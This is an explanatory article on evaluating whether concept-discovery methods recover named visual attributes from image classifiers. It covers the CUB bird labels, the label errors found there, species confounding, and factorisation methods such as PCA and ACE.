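# Testing whether concept-discovery methods recover human-named attributes in image classifiers

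## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that labels a photograph from a fixed list of options, such as bird species. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until the labels come out right, but nobody specifies which visible properties it should use. Concept-discovery methods search a trained network for patterns that people might recognise, such as "red", "small" or "striped". They work without a list of what to look for, which makes them attractive but is also why they need testing. A discovery method always returns something, and a person who looks at the few images that best match a discovered pattern can usually think of a name for it.

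The test uses attributes, which are visible properties that people have already named and labelled image by image, such as "belly pattern: striped". Attributes come in types (colour, size, shape, texture, pattern), and many describe a single body part. A method recovers an attribute if, without ever having access to the labels, it returns a pattern that picks out the images labelled as having that attribute. The test is meant to show how often this happens, for which types of attribute, and what went wrong when it doesn't.

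### From pixels to embeddings

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, called the image's embedding at that layer. The final layer of a classifier computes one weighted sum of the previous layer's embedding for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest sum. So the earlier layers have to produce embeddings that weighted sums can separate by class.

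In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how this arrangement develops across the layers of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photographs. At each of many layers, they trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the class from that layer's output alone, without changing the network. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell almost continuously in between.

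No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the improvement is in the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as computer code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, an embedding may contain the attribute "white" in a form that a simple method can't recover. Training rewards only the separation of classes, so an attribute that doesn't help with that has no particular reason to end up in a convenient form.

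### A concept as a direction

An embedding of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one for each unit of the network. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. Most concept-discovery methods assume that an attribute corresponds to a direction. For example, the further an image lies along the direction for whiteness, the whiter the bird in it should be.

A direction then gives every image a score. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, use the cosine similarity between the image's embedding z and the concept's direction v:

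score = (z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sorting the photographs by score puts the best examples of the concept first. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. That number can come from a direction, a single unit or membership of a cluster.

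Whether a method examines single units or other directions can affect which concepts it finds. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. Rotation destroys no information, and a network with a matching adjustment downstream would give exactly the same answers. Yet the number of distinct human-labelled concepts that lined up with a single axis fell by 80%. The original units in that network therefore matched human concepts better than random directions did. This doesn't mean that every attribute has its own unit, so later methods also search other directions.

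The linear representation hypothesis is the general belief that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the survey also lists a non-linear case for handwritten digits in the image encoder DINOv2. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

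*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) explains that a linear classifier may separate white birds from the rest even if there is no consistent direction in which one could push an embedding to make it "whiter". A labelled probe needs only separability, whereas some discovery methods rely on the stronger property of a consistent direction.

### Reading, building in, discovering

Three different activities share the vocabulary of "concepts", and people often run them together.

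A linear probe can read a chosen attribute out of a trained network if its labels are attributes instead of classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made this idea into a widely used tool in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This direction is the concept activation vector for "striped". The analyst then moves embeddings slightly along it to see whether the network's score for "zebra" goes up. In two standard classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. Because a random set of images yields a vector just as readily, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose effect is not consistent. The method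 tests concepts that the analyst has picked in advance and does not discover new ones.

Another is building a model that must use named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict 112 bird attributes first, wing colour and beak shape among them, and then to predict the species from those predictions alone. A user can correct a wrong wing colour by hand and watch the species change. For present purposes the most telling number is a side result. The bottleneck models got about 3% of attribute values wrong, while linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% wrong. An ordinary classifier does not lay out its attributes as neatly as one trained to do so, even for a reader who has the labels. (Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute values, so in their data knowing the species amounts to knowing the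 attributes. With labels that vary from bird to bird the figures could look different.)

The discovery methods under test receive embeddings but no attribute labels, and they return a set of unnamed directions, clusters or units. Stein and colleagues named theirs by looking at the highest-scoring images, and remark that this takes significant effort when there are many to name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the same trade-off in models with built-in explanations. Labels give control over the concepts but require a lot of human work, and without them somebody has to work out afterwards what the concepts mean.

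Most discovery methods use reconstruction as their measure of success, meaning how well the embedding can be rebuilt by adding the concepts back together. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the final part of the classifier responds proportionately to small changes, its outputs on the rebuilt embeddings differ from the original outputs by at most a constant times the reconstruction error. This guarantee covers only the outputs. The raw axes of the network rebuild every embedding perfectly, and so do randomly rotated axes, even though Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer recognisable concepts after such a rotation. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that any concept in the set corresponds to "white", which has to be checked separately against labels.

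### The whole test on one attribute

Suppose we want to test whether a concept-discovery method recovers the attribute "white" from a classifier for 200 bird species. The photographs usually come from CUB, a public collection of 11,788 bird pictures labeled for 312 attributes.

1. Pass every photograph through the classifier and keep the embedding at one layer. Put the attribute labels away.
2. Run the discovery method on the embeddings. It returns, say, 500 discovered concepts, each of which scores every photograph.
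3. Bring the labels back. For each of the 500, check how well its scores separate the birds labelled white from the others, and keep the best.
4. Put that best score between a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the score of a concept built with the labels, such as a linear probe or the attribute mean (the average embedding of all birds labelled white). The floor is what 500 random directions achieve in the same search.
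5. Edit a photograph so that the white bird turns brown and everything else stays put. The concept's score should drop.
6. If the score in step 3 or the drop in step 5 is disappointing, find out why.

The score in step 3 is very hard to interpret without step 4. Stein and colleagues report figures for "white" on 261 CUB photographs, using embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. They measure the chance that a white bird outscores a bird of another colour, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The attribute mean reached 0.999. The best direction from principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which embeddings vary most, reached 0.985. Random directions reached 0.933, so 0.985 is weaker evidence of recovery than it would seem alone. It covers roughly four-fifths of the gap between random directions (the floor) and the attribute mean (the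 ceiling), and that gap is small. Some rows of the table look mislabelled (one method scores below 0.17 on every attribute, far worse than chance), so the figures are more useful for illustrating the calculation than for ranking methods.

Step 5 is needed because a match is only a correlation. If most of the white birds in the collection are gulls over water, a concept that responds to water will match "white" fairly well. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) combined all the steps in one study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For step 5, they made pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a belly changed from solid to striped.

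### What a pass and a fail would show

Passing steps 1 to 4 shows that one discovered concept tracks the attribute better than chance would explain, on these photographs, in this network and at this layer. Passing step 5 as well makes it much more likely that the concept responds to the attribute itself and not to features that usually appear with it. Neither result shows that the classifier uses the attribute to identify the species. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes. To show that the classifier uses the attribute, one has to change the concept inside the network and see whether the prediction changes.

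A fail is harder to read, because the fault may lie in any of four places.

- **The labels.** Koh and colleagues found CUB's attribute labels noisy enough that they replaced them with a majority vote per species. No concept can agree well with labels that disagree with the pictures.
- **The network.** If even a probe trained on good labels cannot read "white" from the embeddings, there was little for a discovery method to find, at least in linear form.
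- **The method.** Sometimes the probe succeeds and no discovered concept comes close. Klotz and colleagues saw this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. On CUB, with CLIP embeddings, every variant stayed well below the probes.
- **The matching.** The method may have found "striped belly" as one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. A rule that accepts only a single best latent would then record a failure.

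A discovered concept that matches no attribute may still be real, since people label only what they thought of labelling. Stein and colleagues' method returned a concept whose top images all show a bird in someone's hand, and CUB has no label for that. Bau and colleagues met the same limit on a larger scale when they asked raters whether automatic labels described what a unit responded to, counting only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% against 82%, because the available colour and texture labels covered only a minority of what those units picked up. The test therefore measures how much of a human list a method recovers, and is a poor guide to how much of the method's output is worth having.

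### Where the test came from

*Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (Liu, Wiliem and colleagues, 2016) seems to be the first attempt to automate this test. At the time, people checked discovered attributes by eye, which the team estimated would take one worker 320 minutes for five methods with 32 attributes each. Their automatic test assumes, following earlier work by Parikh and Grauman, that meaningful attributes lie close to one another when each is written as a list of yes-or-no answers over the same images. They split the human-labelled attributes in two, used one half as the reference, and diluted the other half with random attributes until it lay as far from the reference as the discovered set did. The score is the percentage of human-labelled attributes in the diluted mixture, so even this early test placed methods on a scale between noise and human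 labels.

On a set of everyday objects and animals, a method called PiCoDeS scored 81.2, and a hashing method that divides the data with random planes scored 3.4. Volunteers who looked at the resulting image groups found a consistent visual idea in 71% of cases for PiCoDeS and 0% for the hashing method. The score and the volunteers' judgments agreed less closely on a set of scenes, where PiCoDeS scored 70.5 but volunteers found a consistent idea in only 43% of cases. The score also rates a whole set of discovered attributes at once, so it can't be used to check whether "striped" is among them. All of these experiments used hand-designed image features rather than a deep network. A follow-up by the same group, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (2016), added a fourth image set, fixed a weakness in the calibration, and compared the procedure to a Turing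 test with a machine as the judge.

Network Dissection applied the question to individual concepts inside trained networks. Bau and colleagues assembled images with labels for 11 colours, 47 textures, 234 parts and 584 objects, along with scenes and materials, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where it responded most strongly and measured their overlap with every labelled region. Colours and textures dominated the early layers of AlexNet, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. This difference suggests that the choice of layer could determine which types of attribute a method recovers. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), again found units more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be.

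### Why encoders often stand in for classifiers

Bau and colleagues mostly dissected classifiers, but many recent tests use general-purpose encoders such as CLIP or DINOv2 (which learned from images without any labels). An encoder outputs an embedding instead of choosing from a list of classes, and other people build classifiers on top, often by adding a single linear layer. One set of embeddings can serve many tasks, so it is useful to know what they contain. Another reason to test encoders is that training a classifier on bird species favors dropping information that doesn't help separate species, so a missing attribute may reflect the training task more than the discovery method.

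Using CLIP in place of a classifier trained only on species names plausibly makes the attributes easier to find, because CLIP's training captions contain words like "white" and "striped". Stein and colleagues repeated their tests on two other pretrained networks, a vision transformer and ResNet-50, and their own method still came closest to the attribute means. But those tests used computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in three colours, which are much simpler than a sparrow's belly pattern.

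## Choosing labelled images and checking the labels

The choice of labelled images partly determines the test's result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran the Network Dissection procedure twice on the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18, once with labelled photographs from ADE20K and once with photographs from Pascal. Of the 123 units they compared, 60 got very different names. One unit was named a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

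Concept activation vectors did no better. For 32 concepts labelled in both collections, the two vectors for the same word pointed in nearly unrelated directions (average cosine similarity below 0.1), although each vector separated the photographs in its own collection well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the mix of pictures in each collection. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20K. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training images, which is sensible but narrows the choice considerably.

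### What the available image sets can test

| Image set | Contents | Attribute types | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White squares, ellipses and hearts on black | Shape, size | Exact |
| 3D Shapes | One object in a plain room | Colour, size, shape | Exact |
| CLEVR | Several objects on a plain surface | Colour, size, shape, material | Exact, object by object |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | Colour, pattern, shape, size, mostly tied to a body part | One worker per image |
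| Animals with Attributes 2 | About 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal | Colour, pattern, size, but also habits | One list per kind of animal |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of faces | Hair colour, facial features, accessories | Image by image |
| DTD | About 5,600 pictures of textures | Texture, pattern | One main texture word per image |
| ADE20K | About 20,000 scenes | Mostly objects and their parts | Outlines around each object |

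The labels of the rendered sets (the first three rows) are exact because the program that drew each picture recorded its settings. 3D Shapes also contains every combination of ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes and four shapes, so an object's colour gives no clue to its shape. A concept that matches "red object" there can't be getting its score from another attribute that usually appears with red.

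A drawback of rendered images is that they look unlike anything in most networks' training data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) used three pretrained models to label images and got far worse labels on 3D Shapes than on photographs, even though its attributes are simple colours and shapes. They suspect that the images' artificial look is the cause. A method may therefore fail a test on rendered images because the images are unfamiliar to the network. Success may also be weak evidence that the method works, since a plain background leaves few other things for it to find.

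Photographs resemble the images that networks train on and that people care about, but human labels contain errors, and attributes tend to occur together. CelebA's 40 attributes include "attractive", "young" and "big nose", which have no exact answer. ADE20K has careful outlines but few attributes in the sense used here, and DTD has textures but no colours or sizes. Network Dissection combined these two collections with others to cover more kinds of concept.

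A subset of ImageNet has labels for the colour, shape, pattern and texture of its objects. It is a less common option, but it suits ordinary classifiers better than most options in the table. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) used 11 of these attributes, including "red", "round", "striped", "furry" and "wet", to probe a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, so the labels described the kind of photograph that the classifier was trained to sort.

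It makes sense to use a rendered dataset and a natural one together. If a linear probe can read "red object" from embeddings of 3D Shapes but the discovery method finds nothing similar, label errors can't explain the failure. Photographs are needed to test whether a success on rendered images carries over to natural attributes, such as those of a sparrow's belly. For body-part attributes, the photographs nearly always come from CUB.

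### CUB has two sets of labels

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs in CUB, with one worker per photograph. The worker marked each of 312 attributes as present or absent, with a certainty score from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). CUB also records the location and visibility of 15 body parts in each image.

Most later work uses the majority-vote version by Koh and colleagues, which gives all photographs of a species the same labels and drops attributes that too few species have, leaving 112. After the vote, a label such as "yellow breast" describes the species and may be false of the bird in the picture.

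Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two versions on the same 112 attributes. For a certainty threshold t, they computed

agreement(t) = (pairs with certainty ≥ t whose two labels match) / (all pairs with certainty ≥ t)

where a pair is one attribute in one photograph. Over all pairs, agreement was about 82%. Keeping only pairs with the highest certainty raised it to about 84% and discarded around 45% of the data, so unsure workers explain little of the mismatch.

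An agreement of 82% is also worse than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most photographs. Workers marked a yellow breast in 1,613 of the 11,788 CUB images, so labelling every image as having no yellow breast would match their labels 86% of the time.

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the mismatch to three causes. First, some labelled attributes aren't visible in the image. For example, the species-level labels give a leg colour even for a photograph of a duck whose legs are hidden under water. Second, majority voting removes differences between birds of the same species, so if fewer than half of the pictures show a male in bright plumage, the males get the label of the duller majority. Third, some workers made mistakes, such as marking body and tail attributes for pictures that show only a head.

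Agreement is markedly lower for tail attributes and fine details of shape than for overall colour and size, and it is lower for parts that are hidden more often. If a method scores worse on tail shape than on overall colour, the labels may therefore explain some of the difference. High agreement on size shows only that the vote changed little, not that the size labels are good.

A common way to prepare the photographs is to resize each one and crop it at random, which can distort the bird's proportions and cut off body parts. Saralajew and colleagues warn that this interferes with size and shape attributes in particular. For their local model, they cropped around the bird and kept its proportions.

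### How many image-level labels are wrong

Using the workers' original labels fixes the problem of voting, but those labels still contain errors. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues picked 11 of the 312 attributes at random and relabelled samples of photographs using a field guide. They counted an attribute as present only if it was visible in the picture. They found that 18.2% of the labels they checked were wrong, and in 93.4% of those the worker had marked an absent attribute as present.

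Their samples held roughly equal numbers of "present" and "absent" labels, so the average hides a large difference between the two. These are the counts for six of the attributes:

| Attribute | "Present" labels checked | Of these, wrong | "Absent" labels checked | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White crown | 500 | 259 | 505 | 4 |
| Blue belly | 271 | 130 | 306 | 0 |
| Striped head | 499 | 234 | 500 | 59 |
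| Red crown | 572 | 177 | 614 | 6 |
| Yellow breast | 518 | 137 | 511 | 6 |
| Hooked seabird bill | 751 | 153 | 753 | 31 |

About a third of the "present" labels checked across the 11 attributes were wrong. A discovered concept that picked out exactly the birds with white crowns would miss half of the photographs labelled as having them, and a careless reader would blame the discovery method rather than the labels.

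Workers also made the opposite error with striped heads, missing them in 59 of 500 photographs labelled "absent", about 12%. If that rate holds for all 10,983 such photographs, the collection has some 1,300 unlabelled striped heads, more than the 805 labelled ones. Some of these misses may arise because CUB lists "eyebrow" as a separate head pattern, which a worker could reasonably have chosen for a pale stripe above the eye. Either way, a concept that finds striped heads correctly would appear to raise many false alarms.

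This tendency towards "present" also matters when comparing the two label versions. In about 65% of the disagreements that Saralajew and colleagues found, the image-level label was "present" and the species-level label was "absent". They attribute these cases to voting, which marks an attribute as absent for the whole species when only a minority of its members show it. But a worker who wrongly marks an attribute as present produces the same pattern, and the relabelling suggests this happens often.

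Labelling errors biased in one direction reduce probe accuracy more than random errors do. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random, their probes' accuracy fell by an average of 9.3% across eight networks, relative to clean labels. CUB's existing errors affected a slightly smaller share of labels but reduced probe accuracy by 13.1% on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify the 200 species.

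### Why species-level labels spoil a discovery test

With species-level labels, a concept that only recognises a species can score well on an attribute. In an invented example, a collection has four species with 100 photographs each, and a discovered concept detects only the marsh gull, giving every marsh gull a score of 1 and every other bird 0. The lower rows give the same measure as the earlier example of "white", which is the chance that a bird with the attribute outscores one without it, counting ties as half.

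| | Hooked bill | Yellow legs | Striped wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh gull | yes | yes | yes |
| Sand finch | no | no | yes |
| Reed wren | no | no | no |
| Hill crow | no | no | no |
| **Score with species-level labels** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Score with image-level labels** | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| **Score with image-level labels, marsh gulls only** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With species-level labels, the gull detector matches the labels for hooked bills and yellow legs perfectly and those for striped wings fairly well, even though it responds to none of these attributes.

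The image-level rows are based on the assumption that the bill is visible in 70 of the marsh gull photographs, the legs in 40, and the stripes in 80 photographs of each striped species. Correcting the labels hardly lowers the scores, because most photographs without a visible hooked bill still show other species, which the detector easily distinguishes from gulls. The score drops to chance only when the comparison is within one species. Image-level labels are therefore necessary for a fair test but not enough, and they are useful mainly because they allow comparison within a species.

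In CUB, each species has only about 60 photographs, so a detector for one species would do poorly on a common attribute such as a yellow belly. A detector for a group of similar species is more likely to be mistaken for an attribute detector. For example, workers marked needle-shaped bills in 289 photographs, about as many as five species have, and a concept that detected hummingbirds would probably match that label very well.

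De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues labelled 200 training pictures of each of 43 types of traffic sign. The only octagonal signs are the 200 stop signs, so no test on these images could distinguish a concept for octagons from a concept for stop signs. The team also labelled whether the sign's pole is visible, which it is in 3,413 of the 8,600 pictures. A visible pole doesn't define any type of sign, so a detector for one type is less likely to be mistaken for a pole detector. Animals with Attributes 2 is a poor choice for this test because it has only one list of attributes per kind of animal, so its labels, like the octagon label, are the same for every picture of a given kind.

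Networks take the shortcut when labels allow it. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each attribute score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see where in the image each score came from. With species-level labels, the patch lay near the right part in 80% of cases for head or bill attributes, but in only 18% for body attributes and 1% for tail attributes. The model mostly predicted body and tail attributes from the head, which is the best clue to the species. After training on image-level labels, the figures were 59% for heads, 46% for bodies and 8% for tails. Blurring parts of the bird also suggested that the model relied on the head when trained on species-level labels.

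The same shortcut explains some high accuracy figures. A model that predicts only the attributes visible in each photograph should match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, because that is how often the image-level labels match them. Concept bottleneck models trained on the species-level labels matched them on about 95% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues scored the same models against the image-level labels and found 81% agreement.

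Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier to name the species from the 112 true image-level labels, without the picture. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Species-level labels would make this task trivial, because each species has its own fixed row that a classifier could look up. The image-level labels therefore carry a good deal of information about species, but an attribute can still vary among images of the same species. Some of that variation is labelling error, and the 37.5% would presumably rise if the labels were cleaner.

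Discovery methods may well find species even though they have no labels to mislead them. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how easily classifiers learn CUB's attributes and its species, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 2.3% for attributes, with linear classifiers on ResNet-18 embeddings, and 65.9% for species, though the comparison isn't quite even because the species figure comes from the model being explained. If species are so much easier to learn, a method that searches for strong patterns in the embeddings will plausibly find species and families before belly colours, and a test that uses species-level labels would count the species and families as successes.

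### Labels written by vision-language models

Labelling thousands of photographs by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and can label whether a photograph shows, for example, a striped wing. Debole and colleagues compared the existing labels with those from three such models. These were CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates things described in words) and a small version of LLaVA (which answers questions about pictures). They measured precision, the share of a model's "present" labels that were right, and recall, the share of truly present attributes that the model marked as present.

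On 3D Shapes, CLIP had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, and LLaVA had 0.13 for both. LLaVA did best on CelebA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. Precision was higher on CUB, where Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and LLaVA had 0.92 and 0.66.

The CUB figures are suspect. Debole and colleagues began each question to LLaVA by naming the image's class, which on CUB is the species. A model trained on text saying that goldfinches are yellow can then answer correctly without using the image. They also used the 112-attribute vocabulary, whose usual labels follow the species, so knowledge of birds would look like an ability to recognize attributes in the image. This can't be the full explanation, since it doesn't obviously account for Grounding DINO's even higher scores. But labels produced this way may reintroduce the species confounding that image-level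 labels are supposed to remove.

These results date from April 2025, and the team left out larger models because of their cost. Much stronger models exist now, so the error rates probably overstate the problem today. An easy test would be to ask a current model about the photographs that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled by hand, without telling it the species.

A labelling model, however strong, should be independent of the network under test. Otherwise the test risks being circular. If CLIP writes the labels and the test then searches CLIP's embeddings for matching concepts, the labels and the concepts can share the same mistakes, and the match will look better than it is.

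People should also control the list of attributes. Debole and colleagues examined lists of supposedly visible bird features that earlier projects had generated for CUB with language models. The lists included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice".

Another way to avoid labelling is to compare discovered concepts with those of a supervised model. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, and tested how well the autoencoders' latents reproduce the concepts of a concept bottleneck model. They describe the bottleneck model as a partial reference and caution that human-provided concepts are biased and incomplete. Any shortcuts the bottleneck model learned in training also affect the comparison. If it predicts tail colour from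 the head, a latent that does the same will count as a good match.

### A checklist for the labels

- **Labels for each image.** On CUB, use the original workers' labels and leave out pairs with a certainty of 1, because "not visible" isn't the same as "absent". Relabel a sample of the "present" photographs for each attribute by hand. If half of them are wrong, as with white crowns, drop the attribute or correct all of its labels.
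- **Enough positives.** Blue bellies shrink from 271 photographs to 141 after correction, and to about 70 if half go into a test set. A concept that catches half of those 70 might really catch anything from 38% to 62%, which is too vague to rank methods.
- **Attributes that vary independently of class.** For each attribute, count the species that have photographs both with and without it, and compare scores within those species. Where no such species exist, the test can't separate the attribute from the class, however good the labels are.
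- **A held-out split.** Choose the best-matching concept on one set of photographs and report its score on another, since the best of 500 candidates will partly owe its place to luck. CUB's standard split reserves 5,794 photographs for testing. It is also worth keeping whole species out of the first set: a concept that won its place by detecting gulls will do badly on photographs without gulls. Photographs from the network's own training set seem to be acceptable for fitting probes, as de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found no loss of test accuracy when they reused them.

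## Extracting candidate concepts from the network

A discovery method turns the embeddings of the prepared photographs into a list of candidate concepts without using the attribute labels. Most methods solve nearly the same mathematical problem but make different assumptions about what concepts are like, and an assumption that suits colours may not suit belly patterns. Four decisions made before choosing a method also affect which attributes it can find.

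### Decisions that come before the method

Extracting concepts requires choosing a layer of the network. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) developed ACE, an early method for discovering visual concepts automatically, and tried it on several layers of the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3. They chose a late layer as a compromise because earlier layers are better with textures and colours and later layers with objects, as in AlexNet. Most of the methods below also use layers near the end of the network, which may put colour and pattern attributes at a disadvantage.

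One way to choose a layer is to try many and keep the one whose concepts best match the labels. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did roughly this with ADE20K, using the labels of its training images to choose a layer and a trained autoencoder, then reporting results on separate images. This is a fair way to learn what a method can achieve at its best, but anyone comparing methods needs to know that the labels helped with the discovery.

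Researchers must also choose between one embedding for the whole photograph and one for each piece of it. A whole-image embedding combines the bird, the branch and the sky, so the pattern on a small belly may contribute little to it. Vision transformers, the networks used in DINOv2 and many versions of CLIP, divide the image into a grid of patches and compute an embedding for each. Beattie and colleagues used 256 patches per image from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Each concept then has 256 scores per photograph, whereas a label such as "striped belly" applies to the whole photograph. When they compared butterflies, they kept only each concept's highest score in each photograph. Using the highest score works well for small markings, but a single mistaken patch can cause a false positive.

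Some methods work on one class at a time, because their purpose is to explain why a classifier recognises a particular class, such as zebras. This helps with finding attributes, because a concept discovered among gulls alone can't be just a gull detector. But a method that runs separately on each of CUB's 200 species has few photographs per run and returns 200 separate lists of concepts. "Striped" may appear in several of these lists as different directions.

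With most methods, the user must also set the number of concepts in advance. ACE looks for 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 10. The autoencoders of Beattie and colleagues have 16,384 latents. If a method returns only 100 concepts, CUB's 112 usual attributes can't each have a separate one. A very large dictionary avoids this limit but may divide one attribute among several concepts.

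### One problem, different constraints

Put the embeddings in a matrix A, with one row per image (or per patch). A discovery method looks for k concepts, which form the columns of a matrix V, and for a matrix U that holds a score for every image on every concept, so that

A ≈ UVᵀ

For a single image i, this says that the embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the concepts:

aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

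A review of the field, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), sorts the methods for finding such concepts into clustering and matrix factorisation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both families minimise the same quantity,

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the embeddings and their rebuilt versions. Only the constraints on U and V differ.

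The constraints matter because this quantity alone can't single out one set of concepts. For any invertible k × k matrix Q,

UVᵀ = (UQ)(Q⁻¹Vᵀ)

One can blend the concepts in infinitely many ways and keep the same reconstruction by adjusting the scores to match. A constraint rules out most of these blends. It is in effect an assumption about what concepts are like, and a method is likely to recover an attribute only if that assumption roughly holds for the attribute.

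An image's score for a concept can be its entry in U or the cosine similarity between its embedding and the concept's direction in V, which Stein and colleagues used for "white". The two scores can disagree. If a concept for egrets already accounts for an egret's whiteness, the image may score zero on "white" in U even though its embedding points clearly in the white direction. A comparison of methods should therefore state which score it uses.

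### Clustering image segments

In k-means clustering, each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The method replaces each embedding with the centre of its cluster and chooses the k centres to minimise the total squared distance between embeddings and their centres. It favours groups of embeddings that lie close together and occur often.

ACE applies k-means to pieces of images:

1. Take 50 images of one class and cut each into 15 large, 50 medium and 80 small segments, following the visible boundaries. That makes up to 7,250 segments.
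2. Enlarge each segment to the classifier's input size, fill the empty space with grey, and keep its embedding at one layer.
3. Group the embeddings into 25 clusters and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
4. Drop clusters that have few members or come from only a few images, such as one lawn cut into many pieces.
5. Rank the remaining clusters by their influence on the class, using the method of Kim and colleagues.

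The clusters look coherent to people. Volunteers shown six image segments picked out the one that didn't belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But when asked to describe a cluster in one word, only about 56% chose the most common word or a synonym, so a coherent cluster may not correspond to a single named attribute.

ACE assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, which is awkward for attributes. A piece of a white, striped wing has both a colour and a pattern, but it must join the white segments, the striped ones, or a small cluster of segments that are both. ACE also tends to return near-duplicates. In one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts.

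ACE has a more basic problem with size attributes. It enlarges every segment to the same size, so a small bird and a large one can produce similar inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues present it as an advantage that ACE put two car windows in the same cluster even though one was twice as big as the other, but this would be a disadvantage in a test of "small" and "large".

### Directions of greatest variance

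Principal component analysis (PCA) instead requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another and to have length 1:

VᵀV = I

The first concept is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Each later concept is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. No other set of k directions reconstructs the embeddings with less error than the first k concepts.

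PCA therefore favours attributes that vary a lot across the chosen images. In a collection of only dogs, it may miss the dog's head, because every picture has one, so it contributes little variance. Fel and colleagues point out that analysing all classes together reduces this problem. Even then, a rare belly pattern changes few embeddings and may end up in a late component, mixed with other things.

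PCA's directions are at right angles to each other, which makes it hard for them to match each value of an attribute that has several. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of red, green and blue objects. Subtracting the overall average embedding from the average for each colour leaves three vectors that add up to zero. If they are equally long, they lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of −0.5 between any two). PCA describes that plane with two directions at right angles, so at most one of them can line up exactly with a colour. In this symmetrical case, the variance is the same in every direction within the plane, so aligning a direction with a colour doesn't improve PCA's objective.

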